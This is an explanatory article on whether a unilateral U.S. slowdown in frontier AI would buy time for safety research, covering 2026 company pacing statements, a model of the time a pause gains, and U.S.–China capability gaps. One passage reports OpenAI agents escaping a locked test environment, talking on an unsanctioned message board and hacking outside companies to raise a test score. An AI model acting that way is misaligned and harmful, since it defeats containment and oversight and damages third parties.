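# Would a Unilateral U.S. Slowdown in AI Buy Time for Safety?

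## What a unilateral American slowdown means

A unilateral American slowdown in artificial intelligence (AI) is a policy under which the United States would slow or stop its development of the most capable AI systems without waiting for China to promise the same. Supporters argue that this would delay the arrival of dangerous AI and give researchers more time to make such systems safe. Opponents call it unilateral disarmament and argue that it would give China the lead and might also make AI more dangerous. The United States has not adopted such a policy, but proposals to slow AI became a central issue in American politics in 2026. These proposals differ considerably in what measures they include and who would carry them out.

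### The terms of the debate

The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. The main ones in the United States are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Frontier models need a great deal of *compute*, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI. Training starts with pretraining, in which computers adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, reward the model for completing tasks. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, which current methods do imperfectly.

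*Timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability. Much of the argument concerns the *takeoff period*, which runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts at almost everything. This period could be short because AI would by then be doing much of the work of building better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

People often confuse two measures of the gap between the countries. The *lead* is how many months ago the leading country had the capability that the follower has today. The *catch-up time* is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's current capability if the leader stopped. If Chinese developers today match what American companies had eight months ago, the lead is eight months. If the Americans then stopped and the Chinese made the same progress at half the American pace, the catch-up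 time would be sixteen months. If the Chinese moved faster than the Americans had, it would be less than eight. Catch-up time depends heavily on *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's advances to the follower through publication, imitation, hiring, theft or *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). Once the leader stops, it produces no new advances for the follower to copy.

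A *pause*, or halt, stops the work that makes frontier models more capable, but people can keep using existing models and doing safety research. A *pause within the lead* ends while the United States is still ahead of China. With a catch-up time of sixteen months, for example, the United States could pause for six months and restart with a smaller lead. An *open-ended pause* would continue even if China took the lead. *Pacing* is the broader term for deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, whether by pausing or by slowing down, and a country can do it alone or with others. A *mutual pause*, which both countries agree to and can verify, is not unilateral.

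### From the bomb to AI

The phrase "unilateral disarmament" comes from the argument over nuclear weapons. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in Britain in 1958, wanted the country to give up its bombs whatever the Soviet Union did. Its opponents would disarm only by treaty. Aneurin Bevan, Labour's foreign affairs spokesman, had made their case in 1957, warning that renouncing the bomb would send a British foreign secretary "naked into the conference chamber", with nothing left to trade. Labour's conference voted for unilateral disarmament in 1960 and reversed the vote in 1961. The party returned to the policy in the 1980s, lost two general elections with it and dropped it in 1989.

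Americans mostly used the phrase as an accusation. The American freeze movement of the early 1980s asked for a halt that both superpowers would observe and verify. President Reagan attacked it anyway, arguing that a freeze would reward the Soviet Union for its military buildup. A call for mutual limits on AI can just as easily sound like a call for America to stop alone.

People who apply the phrase "unilateral disarmament" to AI assume that frontier AI is something like a weapon, and that the main danger lies in who holds it. The analogy is imperfect. A pause would be closer to a freeze than to disarmament, because American companies would keep every model they already have. The case for a pause also rests largely on the fear that a badly aligned system could act against everyone, including the people who built it, whereas a British bomb could not choose its own targets. If that fear is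 right, racing ahead is no protection. But the analogy keeps some force. If a lead in AI turns into military power, even a freeze by one side gives up some advantage, and Bevan's point about bargaining applies to a country that stops before it negotiates.

### How the question became urgent

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be verifiable and include all the key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act. Elon Musk signed the letter, but no leading company stopped. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the idea "made little sense back then". He compares studying the alignment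 of such weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

The Trump administration chose to speed up AI development. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*, and GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes winning that race as the plan's national security and economic imperative. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists removing "onerous regulations" among the plan's aims.

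The companies did not want to stop alone. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism). Anthropic returned to the subject in June with a paper on recursive self-improvement, *When AI builds itself*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company conceded that one firm could pause more easily than several could together, but argued that this would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. Anthropic said a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" (quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations). OpenAI took a different line that week, arguing in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no one lab or company should decide the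 pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, and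 he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

A week after the disclosure, on July 28, employees of the leading companies published a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signers at launch, and Willison, a software developer and blogger, counted 1,324 a few days later. The signers included chief executives and chief scientists. They want the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) stresses that they are asking for the ability to slow down in case it ever becomes necessary. OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee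 Open Letter*, also places the need "at some point in the future".

Amodei went further in September. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. His plan has three steps.

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
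2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend the time on alignment.

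President Trump's policy was still to develop AI quickly. On September 29 he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. One of the six is SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI developer, xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is only "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026). Its terms cover how companies supervise their models, not how quickly they improve them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the bargain as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported in December that the White House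 had since set deadlines. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

Of these documents, only the 2023 letter asked for an immediate stop, and it asked every laboratory in the world. None proposes that the United States halt while China carries on. Amodei's second step comes closest. He writes that companies and governments need not take the steps strictly in order. If the democracies limited their own companies before reaching any understanding with Beijing, the result would be a mild unilateral slowdown.

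### What Anthropic did on its own

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

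*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists other steps the company took at the same time. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the filters that catch misuse, improve. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following.

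Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. Amodei proposes that legislation require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement by adding a fixed delay to each round. If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by at most about an eighth, and 60 to 90 days by at most half to three quarters. The true effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

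Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies from one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gives the same figures. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. The net loss is smaller because Anthropic did not pause its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to a footnote quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders cannot easily rule that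 out, but such a gap would hardly explain why Anthropic moved more than 100 people off model building.

Another commenter there, Roger Dearnaley, explained why a company with these worries might still refuse to stop. Its leaders might think things have an 80% chance of going well if they build powerful AI quickly themselves, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, so they might continue despite an alarming 20% chance of disaster. The numbers are only illustrative, and the reasoning applies to countries only if China's developers would be less careful than America's.

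A more basic difference between a company's slowdown and a country's is that Anthropic's American competitors keep going while it waits. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models. If another American company is level with Anthropic or only a few months behind, the national frontier barely slows. Anthropic's delay therefore reduces the U.S. lead over China only slightly and gives the world little extra time. A national slowdown would have to bind all the frontier companies at once, by law or by an agreement that the government permits. It could gain a lot of time, but the United States could also lose a lot of ground to China.

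Amodei is asking Congress for a law of roughly this kind. Besides risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period, it would let the government block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. It would apply whether or not China passed the same law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Amodei's response to concerns about China, which is that the United States can hold China back in other ways, such as by limiting chip exports, and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

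## The argument in four steps

The case for stopping alone is mostly a claim about timing. Supporters tend to state the argument in a sentence or two, and none seems to have published it as a numbered list, so the four steps below are a reconstruction.

1. If American developers continue at full speed, they will be the first to reach dangerous AI, at a certain date.
2. If they stop, China will become the leader but will reach that level later than the Americans would have.
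3. The world therefore gains the years between the two dates.
4. Safety work done in those years lowers the risk of catastrophe.

"Dangerous AI" can mean any fixed level of capability at which a badly aligned system could cause a catastrophe. Some people would put that level at surpassing top human experts at almost everything, and others would put it lower. The choice matters because the United States could reach one level first and China could still be first to a higher one.

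These steps are consistent with the opponents' main prediction, that China would take the lead. On this view, who leads matters less than when the leader reaches the dangerous level.

The closest published version of this argument is *America First*, a Substack essay written just after the *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026. It starts from two common beliefs that are in tension. One is that slowing down requires a deal with China, because China would otherwise overtake the United States. The other, sometimes held by the same people, is that Chinese models have improved largely by copying American ones. If Chinese progress does depend on American progress, slowing American models might slow the whole world without a treaty. The essay assumes the extra time would be valuable and calls the rest of the argument speculation.

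### How much time a pause gains

The first three steps come down to a subtraction:

*time gained = earliest arrival anywhere with the pause − earliest arrival anywhere without it*

"Arrival" is the date on which someone first builds dangerous AI. Two invented cases show how much the answer can vary.

In the first case, the United States at full speed would arrive at the start of 2030 and China in the middle of that year. Without American advances to copy, China would not arrive until the start of 2033. If the United States stopped, the world's first arrival would therefore come three years later.

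In the second case, China overtakes the United States before either country gets there, and would arrive at the start of 2035. If the United States stopped, China would lose a little help and arrive in the middle of 2035, so the world would gain six months.

The time gained is the American lead at the moment of arrival plus the extra time China needs without new American work to learn from.

| | Gain from the American lead | Gain from slower Chinese progress | Total |
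| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. would be first, in 2030 | 6 months | 2½ years | 3 years |
| China would be first, in 2035 | none | 6 months | 6 months |

In the first case, a pause could buy six months from the U.S. lead and another two and a half years if Chinese developers depend heavily enough on American work. Opponents who count only the lead leave out the larger part of that time, but supporters who count all of it have to show that the dependence is that heavy.

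In the second case, the first step fails. If China is going to be ahead by the time anyone reaches dangerous AI, an American stop might delay American AI by many years but hardly change when dangerous AI first arrives. The longer dangerous AI takes to arrive, the more time China has to close the gap, so the first step is most likely to hold if dangerous AI arrives soon. People who expect it in the mid-2030s need a forecast of who will lead then, because today's American lead is only weak evidence.

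A forecast of Chinese leadership also weakens the opponents' case. If China would lead by 2035 whatever the United States did, a pause could not change who led at the decisive moment. It could only make China take the lead sooner, although several more years of Chinese leadership might still matter a great deal.

The time gained could even be negative, because a pause might send American researchers and investment to China, or persuade the Chinese government to spend far more to seize its chance. In the first case, the pause would make dangerous AI come sooner only if China developed it before 2030, which would require China to move faster alone than the Americans had been moving in the lead. In the second case, China would only have to develop it before 2035, which would happen if such a boost outweighed the loss of American help.

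### What the argument assumes

The Americans must stay ahead all the way to the dangerous level to be first, but must stop before reaching it for a pause to help. Nobody knows exactly where that level is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, points out that the field has no reliable way to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, and therefore recommends conservative limits that take effect early. If the government waited for clear evidence, an American company might already have built a dangerous model, and the pause would then gain nothing.

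The relevant date is when someone builds the first dangerous model, which may be well before the public sees it. *America First* suggests that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly while continuing to advance internally, which would keep their lead over Chinese imitators. That might delay China, but it would not delay the first dangerous model if an American company built it in private.

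The claim that China would take longer assumes that every American frontier company stops, that none moves its research abroad, and that no third country takes over the work. It also assumes that China loses something important when American progress ends. Chinese developers could still distill existing American models or steal their weights. They would lose only the chance to do the same with the models that American companies would have built later.

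The subtraction counts every year equally, but some years are worth more to safety researchers than others. They might learn much more from a year studying models just short of the dangerous level than from a year with weaker models. If so, the time gained from an early pause would be less useful. Amodei raised this kind of objection to the 2023 proposal in his remark about experimenting on bacteria.

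The final step depends on researchers learning something useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a laboratory that faces risk both from holding a powerful AI system and from moving to a more powerful one. If compute does not grow, a pause in which the laboratory learns nothing only adds risk, because the laboratory holds the risky system for longer. If compute grows, the result depends on when the pause begins. In the paper's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers total risk even if nobody learns anything, because the laboratory later moves faster and spends less time at each dangerous level. The same pause raises risk if it begins after about month 13, when the system on hand is already more dangerous. The early pause lowers risk only if moving faster does not make each step disproportionately riskier, which is a large assumption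 for a laboratory hurrying to make up lost time.

For a pause to make the world much safer, whoever builds dangerous AI first also has to use the safety research. If the United States has stopped for good, that will be a Chinese developer. Even if American researchers spent three years working out how to align advanced systems, the world would be little safer unless developers in China adopted their methods. Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* about any developer that drops out of a race. The remaining developers still pose the same risks, although safety research that the dropout shares with everyone can help somewhat. Keeping alignment research secret would therefore defeat the purpose of an open-ended pause, though secrecy makes sense for research that would help China catch up.

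Even if all four steps are right, it does not follow that the United States should stop. The extra time would lower the risk, but China taking the lead might raise it again if Chinese developers were less careful or the shift in power led to war.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing for himself, reasons about countries much as Dearnaley did about companies. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, and a 60% chance if its rival does. If the rival is certain to rush ahead, racing gives you a lower risk of extinction and, if humanity survives, a better world.

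The four steps give a reason to think that the 60% risk from the rival's AI is too high. If your country stops and this delays the rival by three years, the rival's AI may be safer than it would have been. Suppose three years of research cut its risk from 60% to 45%. Stopping would then give humanity a 55% chance of survival, compared with 50% from racing, but in a world led by the rival. Someone who cares only about survival should stop, but someone who thinks a world under the rival would be nearly as bad as extinction should not. If the research cut the risk only to 55%, racing would still be better both for survival and for keeping the rival from leading. The 45% and 55% risks are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on the size of the effect in the fourth step.

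### Pausing within the lead

The argument for a pause shorter than the American lead is different because China never becomes the leader. Carlsmith calls such a pause "burning a lead" rather than "dropping out of the race". In the first invented case, a one-year pause would move America's arrival from 2030 to 2031. The world would gain one year instead of three, but an American company would still get there first and could apply that year's lessons to its own models.

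A pause that only uses up an existing lead avoids the largest objection to an open-ended pause, but it strictly limits the time gained. Carlsmith notes that such a pause provides only as much time as the lead, which might not be much if everyone is racing. The gain will often be smaller than the length of the pause, because developers can make up lost time after they restart, using more compute and the research that continued during the pause.

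In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates how much time two kinds of delay would gain. The group's model implies that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since the company's research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei also wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, but they suggest that a rule that slows every round of self-improvement gains more time than a single delay to one stage of training.

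A country could also slow down without stopping. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of AI agreements, finds that the follower overtakes a leader who moves more slowly than the follower's own research, unless the leader finishes first. The United States could therefore stay ahead for a long time at a reduced speed, as long as it moved at least as fast as Chinese developers could on their own. But the study also finds that even a slowdown that keeps the lead shortens the later catch-up time, so the United States would have less time for a full stop if it needed one near the dangerous level.

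Some of the strongest supporters of racing China also support pausing within the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in June 2024 to compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would let it "cash in" some of its advantage to get safety right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes him and objects that he assumed the American government would treat safety as an important goal. That assumption is a serious weakness, because the rivalry that produced the lead would also give whoever held it reasons to keep it. A company or a president could always argue that a slightly larger lead would be safer.

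Nick Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, describes a more detailed version called Plan B. The United States would build a lead of at least a year, develop the most capable systems it could still control, and then use the lead to have those systems do alignment research. It would also sabotage uncooperative projects, including Chinese ones. Marsh thinks Plan B is much worse than an international agreement, because it could escalate to war and would concentrate power in a few hands. Although Plan B is unilateral, it involves much less restraint than people usually have in mind when they talk about the United States stopping alone.

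### Who wants America to stop alone

Hardly any prominent advocates of a pause ask for an open-ended one by the United States alone. The blogger Scott Alexander satirizes the confusion between a negotiated pause and a unilateral one in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue. A supporter proposes that America and China negotiate a transparent and enforceable pause. The opponent replies that America cannot stop unilaterally, and repeats this each time the supporter explains the proposal again.

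Alexander has the supporter quote three real advocates. PauseAI, the largest activist group in the field, writes that it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of a halt, writes in his book that the goal is for enough major powers to show they are willing to stop together, not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of pause protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world. A conditional pause takes effect only if the others stop too, so nobody has to stop first.

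Real exchanges have gone much like the dialogue, though its opponent is a caricature. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts the reply of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The think tank pointed out that soon after the statement, the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment, and concluded that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

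Advocates are partly responsible for the misunderstanding. Critics have quoted PauseAI's website as urging that "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now." This can be read as a moral appeal for each government to stop doing something dangerous whatever the others do, while the group works for a treaty as the real solution. Taken literally, though, it asks the United States to go first. Some activists personally think a unilateral pause would be safer than none, because other countries would lose the American research they imitate. This is almost exactly the second step of the argument. Krueger also says he concentrates on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down. Americans who hear demands aimed only at their own government can easily miss what advocates say about China.

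Alexander's supporter challenges opponents to name someone who really wants a unilateral pause. Lifland is a reasonable answer, at least for a temporary pause. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, he thinks America should resume development as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down. He does not expect the American pause to be enough by itself, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead is far shorter than that.

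Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, took a related view in his 2023 essay *We're not ready*. He was hopeful about a moratorium even if it began without any sign of progress on international enforcement, because it would send other countries a strong signal about the danger, though he said he had very low confidence in this. Both men value a pause partly for its influence on China, which the four steps leave out.

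Another kind of argument for a unilateral pause doesn't depend on gaining time. Carlsmith lists several reasons a developer might drop out of a race. One is that it refuses to be the one who destroys humanity, even if someone else will do it anyway. Someone who holds that view would want the United States to stop even if stopping gained no time.

Roussel and colleagues defend a unilateral pause on grounds of self-interest. In their model, each of two countries either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both. If a country thinks the catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, it does better to pause even while its rival races. This can happen when the leader is far enough ahead that it would probably win even if it paused. The result is therefore more useful to a country with a large lead than to one only months ahead.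 The model has no dates, so it cannot show how much time a pause would gain.

Amodei rejects a unilateral American pause outright, though he has slowed his own company and wants a law that would bind American developers whether or not China passed one. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he wrote on December 6 that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that includes China. He put the chances of that at "very low" but thought it worth trying, since a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two. He considers a looser global slowdown more realistic. Under it, democracies would adopt their own controls and constrain China through security and export measures, while China would limit its own development because AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

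Supporters of a pause disagree about what America should do if China refuses to join. In that case, Amodei would not start a pause, while Lifland would start one and then end it. Only someone who would keep America paused as China moved ahead needs all four steps to be true.

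## How far behind China is and when it might lead

Whether American developers would be the first to reach dangerous AI depends on how large their lead is and how long it lasts. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to twelve months behind the best American ones. There are fewer forecasts of when China might overtake the United States, and they depend heavily on how soon China can make enough advanced chips of its own.

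### How to measure a lead

Testers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored problems. The press often reports the gap between U.S. and Chinese models as a percentage of the score. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which found a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3%.

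Percentages like these are hard to interpret. If the best models all score near the top of a test, a large difference in ability can show up as only a few points. Percentages also don't measure how long the gap would take to close.

A better method is to measure the lead in months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a technique from exam design. The technique estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then gives each model the single score that best predicts its results. Success on harder benchmarks therefore raises a model's score more, and models can be compared even if they weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average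 of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

Even on a good index, a gap in points does not convert reliably into months. The American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are now mostly Chinese, have trailed it by 8 points on average since January 2026. At that rate they would be nearly seven months behind, but Epoch AI measures the lag by release dates at only four months. The two figures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Just after a big American release, a Chinese model can score far below the new leader and still match one that led a few months earlier.

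### The best Chinese models in 2026

The measures diverged most in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 at 57 on its Intelligence Index, third in the world and three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released five weeks earlier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's comfortable lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed.

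A week later, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published less flattering results from tests of Kimi K3's hacking skills. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, and only a small set of tests. Still, hacking is one of the abilities that would make a badly aligned system dangerous, so this gap matters more here than a gap in web design.

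Several testers have also estimated the lag in months. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, with American ones in five fields, including mathematics and software development. The model did worse than DeepSeek's own technical report had suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. AISI based its estimate on 70 narrow hacking tests, which *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) placed Kimi K3 on both the Epoch and the Artificial Analysis indexes.

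| Source of estimate | What it compared | Chinese lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Best models at each date since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| AISI, in Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

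The bottom figure is the outlier and deserves less trust, because more than half of the Artificial Analysis index consisted of agent tasks and short coding problems, which are visible and easy to train for. AISI's figure does show China catching up, since the lag on the same kind of test was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI also found a somewhat longer lag on long hacking tasks than on short ones.

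The newest scores show a wider gap than the July ones. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index around nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In mid-November, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, the highest of any open-weight model in the comparison, and the next Chinese model scored 33. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 the same month. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, so Moonshot is roughly level with Meta and well behind the American leaders. The comparison leaves out Chinese models whose weights are secret, and one of those could be better.

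Some of the change since July comes from new American models and some from the harder tests, and the published scores don't separate the two. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work from Surge AI, which sells AI training data, is even harsher. The best American model passes 10.8% of attempts, and the Chinese models pass between 0 and 1.6%. The pass mark is so strict that one of Google's smaller models passes only 0.8%, so the benchmark exaggerates differences. But the results fit a pattern in which Chinese models look closest on short, familiar tests and furthest behind on long, realistic work.

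At the end of November, the technology site Tom's Hardware published a forecast that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, blames export controls, a crackdown on distillation, and other pressures. Nine months is the middle of the six-to-twelve-month range Amodei gave the same week.

### Models the public has not seen

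All these estimates use release dates, which can be months later than the date a company first had the capability. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and selected partners got it on April 7. Anthropic released the first comparable public model, Fable 5, on June 9, fifteen weeks after its staff got access to Mythos Preview. The two models score almost the same on Epoch's index.

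If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the true American lead is longer than the lead measured from public releases by the difference in delay. The blogger scaling01 thinks American companies do wait longer, because they test more thoroughly for safety and worry about the legal risks of releasing models that can hack or help make weapons. Anthropic's recent decision to pause general releases of new frontier models will widen the difference. If China then appears to be closing the gap, the cause may be American caution about releases more than Chinese progress. In future, public releases could instead overstate the American lead, because some Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private.

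The same analysis projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview between December 2026 and March 2027, about eight and a half to eleven months after its April release. This lag is longer than the five months it measured on the same index because the trend lines show Chinese models improving more slowly than the American frontier.

### Chips, electricity, talent and money

China's main weakness is compute. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published that May, cites an analysis of the production plans of Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, and the American company Nvidia. The analysis found that Huawei's chips would supply 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and only 2% in 2027. That percentage can fall without Huawei's output shrinking, because Nvidia's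 is growing so quickly. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they struggle to mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need.

Chinese developers have much more compute than these figures imply, because they also use American chips. They bought some before the export controls, and others are smuggled in. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese developers can also legally use American chips in other countries, because US law restricts the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models this way in Southeast Asian data centers. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

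American policy affects the ratio of American to Chinese compute at least as much as Chinese production does. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if Washington also allowed sales of advanced chips to China, only about twice as much. The Trump administration later lifted its ban on one such chip, Nvidia's H200, but Beijing turned the chips away, apparently to protect its own industry.

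China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its power is cheap. This helps it run less efficient chips but cannot make up for a shortage of chips. If China solved its chip problem, though, it could probably build data centers faster than the United States, where new data centers often wait years for a grid connection.

China also has plenty of talent. It produces 41% of the top AI research papers, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report. Most of its labs publish their models' weights, so an improvement at one is soon available to the rest. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, credits this openness with keeping the labs near the frontier despite their shortage of compute.

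The investment gap is much larger. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. State funding narrows that gap, but outsiders can only estimate by how much.

### The ten-year chip plan

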